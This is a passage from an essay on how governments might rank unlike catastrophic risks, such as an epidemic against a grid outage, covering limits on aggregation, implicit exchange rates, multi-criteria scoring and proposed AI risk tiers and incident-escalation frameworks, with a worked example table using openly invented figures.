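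Voorhoeve accepts this result and compares it to a promise. You may keep your spare room empty even if an asylum seeker needs it. Once you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, even though you may break the promise to give the room to the asylum seeker. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but the ranking is still awkward, because officials expect the order of two cyberattacks to stay the same when somebody adds a disease to the list.

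Voorhoeve also considers only choices whose outcomes are certain. An epidemic that kills 5,000 people in a country of 67 million gives the average person about a 1 in 13,400 chance of dying. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, Michael Otsuka holds that many people's complaints about a low risk of death should not be added together to outweigh one person's certainty of serious harm. If small risks of death can't be added together either, limits on aggregation no longer clearly favour preventing the epidemic over the outage.

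### Why a hidden exchange rate is worse

Governments have to choose which risks to reduce even if philosophers can't agree on a unit for comparing them. Suppose an agency can spend its last $10 million on vaccines that would prevent 5 expected deaths or on grid repairs that would prevent $50 million in expected losses. If it chooses the repairs, it implicitly treats each death as no worse than a $10 million loss.

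Unstated rates can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a health department rejects a programme costing $5 million per death prevented, while an energy department funds one costing $20 million per death prevented. Moving $20 million from energy to health would prevent four deaths instead of one. Officials are unlikely to notice this unless both departments publish their figures.

Raz could reply that someone can reasonably choose the grid repairs without setting a price on life. That may be true of a single choice, but it doesn't justify a pattern of choices that lets more people die for the same money.

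Public opinion also sets some limits. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, by cost-effectiveness. Their proposed ranking put capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis, which caused outrage. Voorhoeve takes the outrage as support for his view. The case also shows an advantage of publishing a ranking, because people could see what the method implied and object before anyone died as a result.

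### Alternatives to a single ranking

The least controversial alternative is a profile, which lists deaths, costs, duration and other measures separately, much as the American risk assessment did. In multi-criteria scoring, an analyst gives each measure a score and a published weight, then adds up the weighted scores. A more cautious method ranks one risk above another only if the first is worse on every measure, and otherwise leaves the two unranked.

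Regulators could also use the same procedure to set a separate threshold for each domain. Caputo and colleagues propose something close to this for AI in a memo that came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford. Their tiers reflect expected harm, and developers choose the safeguards for each tier in advance. For cyber risks, they recommend thresholds of the form "X% chance of Y harm", since there are many past incidents to learn from. Where numbers are too uncertain, analysts would use a set of representative scenarios, with a fully realised disaster as the top tier and partial versions below it. If scenarios don't work either, the tiers would depend on what a model can do.

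This would give every domain a threshold without waiting for the biological data to become as good as the cyber data. But the same tier could still mean different amounts of harm in different domains, so the tiers shouldn't be used to divide a budget among them.

Gomez and colleagues test AI incidents against eight criteria, including severity, spread across borders, irreversibility and near misses. Depending on the answers, an incident is escalated internationally, prompts an alert or is discarded. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger escalation before anyone knows whether harm has followed, so nobody has to invent a death toll for them.

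Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The trial also showed a drawback of keeping harms separate. Sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but 4 in none, and the framework has no way to combine categories. Both cases still led to escalation after the researchers grouped related incidents and judged their severity together, so the result depended partly on how they defined an incident. They acknowledge that severity levels involve "implicit commensuration", meaning that rating both deaths and distress at level 4 treats them as comparable without explaining why.

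### The same epidemic and outage, compared two ways

The table applies multi-criteria scoring to the 5,000-death epidemic and the $100 billion outage. It includes 1,000 indirect deaths from the outage, the low end of the plausible range for a blackout of that size. The epidemic's cost and both figures for lasting illness are invented. Each measure has a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means 10,000 deaths, $200 billion in losses or 100,000 people with lasting illness.

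| | Epidemic | Outage | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5,000 (50 points) | 1,000 (10 points) | 50% | 20% |
| Economic loss | $40 billion (20 points) | $100 billion (50 points) | 30% | 70% |
| Lasting illness | 20,000 people (20 points) | 2,000 people (2 points) | 20% | 10% |
| Total with weights A | 35 | 20 | | |
| Total with weights B | 26 | 37 | | |

The epidemic is worse with weights A and the outage is worse with weights B. Each set of weights implies an exchange rate between deaths and money, about $33 million per death for A and $6 million for B. The rate also depends on the range of each scale. If 100 points for economic loss meant $1 trillion instead of $200 billion, weights A would imply $167 million per death, although the published percentages would be the same. Analysts should therefore publish the ranges and the implied dollar value of a death along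 with the weights.

Uncertainty about the outage's death toll affects the ranking as much as the choice of weights does. With weights A, the outage ranks as worse than the epidemic if it kills more than about 3,900 people, and the plausible range is 1,000 to 20,000.

Suppose one event ranks above another only if it is worse on deaths, lasting illness and cost. This rule can't rank the epidemic against the outage, because the epidemic causes more deaths and illness but the outage costs more. If the outage killed 7,900 people, it would be worse on deaths and cost, but the rule still couldn't rank them because the epidemic would cause more lasting illness. A pandemic that kills 840,000 people, leaves millions ill and costs trillions would rank above this outage under the rule, and also under any positive weights on the three measures.

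That agreement depends on which measures are in the table. If "households without power" were added, even the 840,000-death pandemic would no longer be worse on every measure. To still rank the pandemic as worse, analysts would have to leave out measures that describe only one kind of disaster, or accept that hundreds of thousands of deaths outweigh a few days without electricity.
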